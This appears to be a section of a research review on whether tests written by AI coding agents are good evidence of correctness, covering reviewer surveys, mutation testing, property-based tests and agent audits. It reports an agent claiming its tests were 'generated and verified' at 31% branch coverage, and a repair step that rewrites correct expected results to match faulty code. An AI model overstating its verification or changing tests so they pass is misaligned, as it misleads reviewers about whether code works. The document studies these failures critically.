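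The AIDev pull requests date from the period when unreviewed merges were most common, so their merge rates are a poor guide to what reviewers think of tests. They are an even poorer guide to correctness, because projects can merge faulty changes and reject correct ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) checks which of the agents' merged requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. This catches some mistakes that reviewers missed, but a faulty change still counts as a success if nobody reports the fault in that time.

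### What reviewers say they want

Repository records rarely show why a reviewer trusted a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

Most of them (64.9%) said they began with less trust in the correctness of AI-written code. About 24% reported the same trust in both, and 11% trusted the AI-written code more. The importance of tests depended on the question:

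| Question | Answer about tests | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most often convinces you to approve? | Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| How do you verify complicated logic? | Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| What makes you stop and ask for more information? | Missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| What would you most like to receive at the start? | A minimal reproduction of the problem, or test-first evidence | 45.2% | 37.7% |

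Tests were the most common reason to approve human-written requests, but for AI-written ones they came second, far behind the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases, which 55.2% chose. Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.

Reviewers thus reported using tests more on AI-written code while relying on them less. This makes sense if they use tests to investigate a change but don't consider a pass enough to approve it. Only 15% said they would trust an AI's complicated logic because the tests passed. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." That caution fits the BOBA results, where agents' passing runs were very weak evidence. But the survey didn't separate tests by author, so the answers may also refer to a project's existing tests or the reviewer's own.

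For both human-written and AI-written requests, respondents most wanted a clear statement at the start of what the change is for, followed by a reproduction or test-first evidence. For AI-written requests, a summary of which parts the AI had generated came close behind at 35.6%, compared with 11.7% for human-written ones.

The survey's design may have exaggerated the contrast. Each question about human-written requests came before its AI version on the same page, which encouraged people to answer the two differently. Participation was also voluntary, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

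Reviewers who say they distrust AI-written code can still miss its faults. Even those who prefer to reason through the critical cases can overlook one, as many programmers did when they judged generated assertions. People may not even act on the distrust they report. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

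## How can accompanying tests be made stronger evidence?

Agents and reviewers can make a passing test suite stronger evidence that the code is correct, but each method addresses a different weakness. Most methods make the tests more thorough, and few check whether the expected results are right.

### Tests that check too little

Agents sometimes stop testing early. In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) describe asking Google's Gemini CLI to write tests covering as much as possible of a Java class that parses command-line options. The agent reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests, but when asked for the coverage, it gave 42% of lines and 31% of branches. The paper's supervisor program, also called SCATE, measures coverage after each round, then prompts the agent for more tests, gives it a tool for analysing the code the tests missed, or stops. It raised line coverage by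 32.3% with Gemini CLI and by 6.0% with Claude Code.

Higher coverage doesn't help if the tests check little of what they run. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, report that an ordinary prompt produced the earlier suite with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%. They propose MutGen, which tells the model which mutants its tests have missed:

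1. Remove the comments from the code and have the model summarise what the code does.
2. Run a mutation tool and list each mutant, with its changed line and whether the tests killed it, missed it or never reached it.
3. Give the model the summary, the code and this list, and ask for new tests.
4. Run the tests, send each failing one back for repair, and keep those that pass.
5. Repeat with the remaining mutants until the score stops rising.

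One function checks dates and rejects a day in April if `day < 1 || day > 30`. A mutant changes `<` to `<=`, so it also rejects April 1. Models usually tested April 0, which both versions reject. Only a test with April 1 kills the mutant, and seeing the changed line makes that date an obvious choice. MutGen killed all of this function's mutants after two rounds, while the ordinary prompt stayed at 53% through four rounds.

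Wang and colleagues tried MutGen with Llama-3.3-70B on 204 Java functions, 104 from a version of HumanEval and 100 from solutions to LeetCode problems. They compared it with an ordinary prompt and with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model:

| Method | Mutation score, HumanEval | Mutation score, LeetCode | Line coverage, LeetCode | Seconds per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
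| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% | 99.0% | 150 |
| Ordinary prompt | 77.9% | 69.9% | 96.3% | 74–76 |
| MutGen, one round | 89.5% | 89.1% | 98.4% | 126–149 |

After four rounds, MutGen reached scores of 93.3% and 94.7%. The summary contributed more to these scores than the list of mutants did. When the researchers removed one component at a time, replacing the summary with the original comments lowered the score most.

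MutGen's repair step is a problem when the code may be wrong. If a test expects one value and the program returns another, MutGen prompts the model to put the program's value in the test, labeling that value as correct. In the late-fee example with the wrong limit, a test that correctly expected 28 euros for 15 days would fail and expose the fault, but MutGen would change the 28 to 20. The mutation score would then go up, because the altered test passes and kills the mutant that changes the limit from 10 to 11. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original code is correct.

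### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

Meta uses a similar idea to protect existing code against particular kinds of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tool, ACH, and its application to privacy. Given a description of an earlier privacy fault, a model inserts similar ones into other classes. ACH keeps the faults that the existing tests miss, then prompts a model for a test that passes on the real code and fails on the faulty copy. Engineers review the test together with an example of a fault it catches.

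ACH produced 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes. Of these, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and ACH classified 4,660 of those as changing the program's behaviour. It generated 571 tests, about one for every 55 of the original mutants. Nearly half of the tests (277) ran no additional lines, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, with rates of 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp. They rated 36% as possibly or definitely relevant to privacy. Acceptance shows that engineers found the tests useful, but not that the tests later caught real faults.

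*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls ACH's tests "hardening" because each is known to catch a fault that no existing test catches. This guarantee covers only future changes, because every ACH test must pass on the current code and so can't expose a fault that is already there.

### Thorough tests of a program that is already wrong

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined the harder case, where models write both the code and the tests. They collected 6,066 faulty programs from five models, choosing the hardest fault for each model and task. They had models write tests for the faulty programs and assembled small suites with the highest available coverage or mutation score.

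On average, the suites chosen by mutation score triggered 32% of the faults, meaning at least one input made the faulty program behave differently from the reference program. They detected fewer than 2%, because the assertions passed despite the wrong result. Suites chosen by branch coverage did no worse, triggering 39% and detecting about 2%. Easier faults would have given higher rates, but the gap between triggering and detecting faults would still be a concern.

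Hamidi and colleagues then took the inputs that triggered faults and had a model write new assertions from the task description, without seeing the code. For the suites chosen by mutation score, this raised average fault detection to about 8.5%, and to 29% in the best case. A user couldn't repeat this exactly without already knowing which inputs trigger a fault. They report no change for suites chosen by coverage, which is odd, since better assertions should help however the tests were chosen.

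### Breaking the code on purpose

A reviewer can apply the idea behind mutation testing without computing a full mutation score. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends "falsification tests", in which someone deliberately breaks the code and checks that at least one unit test fails. He considers this especially important when a single agent writes both the code and the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough.

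For the payment service, a reviewer could ask the agent to tie each payment label to a session instead of a user and rerun the tests. The builder's tests in Sion and April's study missed this fault, so this check would have revealed the gap in them.

An agent that chooses the faults itself could pick ones it knows its tests will catch. The reviewer can instead name the behaviours that matter most, or use a tool such as mutmut, which changes Python code automatically. The main drawback is the time it takes, because each change needs its own test run. Running the tests in parallel requires separate copies of the code, since changes made in the same copy can interfere with each other. Barnes expects this step to be the slowest part of a thorough test procedure.

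Equivalent mutants, such as `days >= 10` in the late-fee function, survive even when no test is missing, which makes the results harder to interpret. They are common among faults that language models write. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants that had survived Meta's existing tests and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. Many of these only added a comment that labeled the code as buggy.

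Software can remove some equivalent mutants. ACH's model recognised 47% of them, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. When a simple program first removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, the combined system recognised 96%, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. Foster and colleagues attribute this result partly to how obvious most of the mutants were. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) compared 12 language models with ten established techniques on Java and C and found that the models did better overall.

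When the tests fail to catch a deliberate fault, the reviewer can ask the agent for an input on which the original and the broken version give different results. If the agent finds one, that input can become a new test. If it doesn't, the reviewer needs an explanation of why no such input exists, and that explanation may be wrong.

### Inputs nobody thought of

In *property-based testing*, the author states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a *generator* produces many inputs to check it. The earlier request for a function that returns a sorted list of scores without changing the original could have this test, written with the Python library Hypothesis:

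```
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort_scores(scores):
    before = list(scores)
    result = sort_scores(scores)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(before)
    assert scores == before
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers, 100 of them by default. The first assertion requires the result to be in order, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass it. The second assertion therefore requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as often as before, so a function that dropped duplicates would fail on [0, 0]. For any list of whole numbers, only one result satisfies both assertions, so they fully define correct sorting without listing any expected results. The third assertion catches the fault in the earlier example, where the function rearranged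 the caller's list. When a test fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller input that still fails, such as [1, 0], which makes the problem easier to understand.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used an agent called Agentic-PBT to write property-based tests for ten widely used programs, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and OpenSSH. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 or GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers filed 180 bug reports from its tests, and 44 of the reports described bugs that others had also reported. Of the other 136, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. They had fixed 23.

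For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being tested, which gave the agent a source for its rules besides the code. But Naziri and colleagues chose which failures to report, so the 65 confirmed bugs don't show how often a failing test is a false alarm. In an earlier evaluation of Agentic-PBT, its developers reviewed 50 of its bug reports and judged 28 to be real bugs. They drew the sample from the more promising reports, so the share of real bugs among all the reports was probably lower.

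Property-based tests seem to work best alongside ordinary ones. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* that each kind alone found 68.75% of bugs and the two together found 81.25%. These percentages would fit 11 and 13 bugs out of 16, in which case combining the two kinds found only two more bugs than either did alone.

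Writing the generator also takes care. The test raises false alarms if the generator produces inputs that the program was never meant to accept, and it misses the same cases as the original tests if the generator is too narrow. For example, a test could try thousands of random amounts to check that repeated payments with one label charge the customer only once, and still miss the fault if every attempt uses the same session. The property can also be wrong, and Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers often miss such errors.

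### An audit by a separate agent

Writing the tests in a separate conversation or with a different model removes only some of the mistakes that a program and its tests share. An auditor can catch more of these mistakes by getting expected results from programs that the code's author didn't write.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for faults in 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each problem, a coding agent received the problem statement and one person's correct solution, but had no access to the official tests or the programs under audit. The agent wrote up to 50 inputs meant to expose mistakes, and the researchers ran every program on them.

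A program that failed still had to go through several checks. The expected output was the one on which most of eight accepted solutions agreed. A separate checker, which a model had written from the problem statement alone, had to confirm that the input was allowed. Where the expected output was in dispute, the researchers consulted more accepted programs or wrote a slow program that tried every possibility. For OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4, the number of suspect programs shrank as follows:

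| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Failed the agent's tests but gave no wrong result on the official ones | 746 |
| After removing programs that the official tests had caught for being too slow | 736 |
| After removing failures that didn't repeat reliably | 729 |
| After correcting expected outputs | 604 |
| After allowing for small rounding differences | 589 |

Of the 589 programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. Xie and colleagues then had a model write new solutions to the affected problems without seeing the expected outputs, and every new solution matched those outputs. At least 2.9% of the audited programs were therefore faulty.

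Five agents together found 906 faulty programs. Checking the inputs was essential because it ruled out 1,094 other programs that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow. It ruled out none of Codex's findings.

The agents' tests add to the official ones but can't replace them. Among programs already known to be faulty, the official tests caught 93.6%, the agents' tests 91.9% to 93.2%, and random inputs 82.7%. An agent typically took 6 to 23 minutes per problem.

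A second experiment more closely resembles bundled tests because language models wrote the programs. On 41 newer problems from Codeforces, another contest site, 63 programs passed the published examples but were wrong. Fifty inputs from Claude Code exposed 95% of them, compared with 81% for the best earlier method. The 63 include only programs that at least one of the compared methods exposed, so the true share is probably lower.

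### What remains without a reference solution

Most new code has no accepted solution to compare it with. Xie and colleagues say they have not extended the method to such tasks, but parts of it could still work.

An agent can write difficult inputs from the request alone, and checking whether an input is allowed doesn't require a reference solution. A crash on an allowed input is usually a fault whatever the expected output, but crashes made up only 7% of Codex's findings. Checking properties that the output should have can also catch some wrong results. If the task is to rewrite code without changing its behaviour, the old version can serve as the reference.

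For other wrong results, an agent could write several programs and look for disagreements. If the request allows only one answer, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong, and it gives the user a specific question to settle. Agreement proves much less. On Codeforces, Xie and colleagues had model-written programs vote on 1,795 expected outputs, and in 15 cases a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one. A slow but simple program can settle some disagreements, but it can also be based on the same misreading. This happened with a newly written solution to one AtCoder problem, and the researchers found out only by trying every possibility.

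Using one accepted solution instead of eight still confirmed 92.5% of the 589 faults, and using three confirmed all of them. Getting one program or set of results from outside the model therefore matters more than collecting many.

### What a reviewer could ask to see

The results suggest several things a reviewer could request along with a passing test suite, although none of these studies tested whether they lead to better decisions:

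- **Measured coverage of the changed code.** Gemini CLI's "verified" tests covered only 31% of the branches.
- **The new tests' results on the old code.** A test that already passes there doesn't show that the change works.
- **The source of each expected result,** such as a sentence in the request, and a list of any results the agent changed after a test failed. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, most of the triggered faults escaped because of the assertions, and MutGen's repair step can turn a correct expected result into a wrong one. The user could approve the most important results.
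- **Deliberate faults chosen by the reviewer,** with the test that catches each one. This would have exposed the suite with full coverage and a mutation score of 4%. For any fault that survives, the agent should supply an input that reveals it or explain why there is none, since 36% of the surviving mutants in Meta's sample were equivalent.
- **A property and a description of the inputs used to check it.** Such tests led to 65 confirmed bugs in mature software, but only the description can show whether the generator left out a case such as a second login.
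- **An audit by a separate agent, for code where a mistake would be costly.** Each reported failure should come with evidence that the input is allowed and a source for the expected result, because the AtCoder audit discarded more programs for invalid inputs than it confirmed as faulty.
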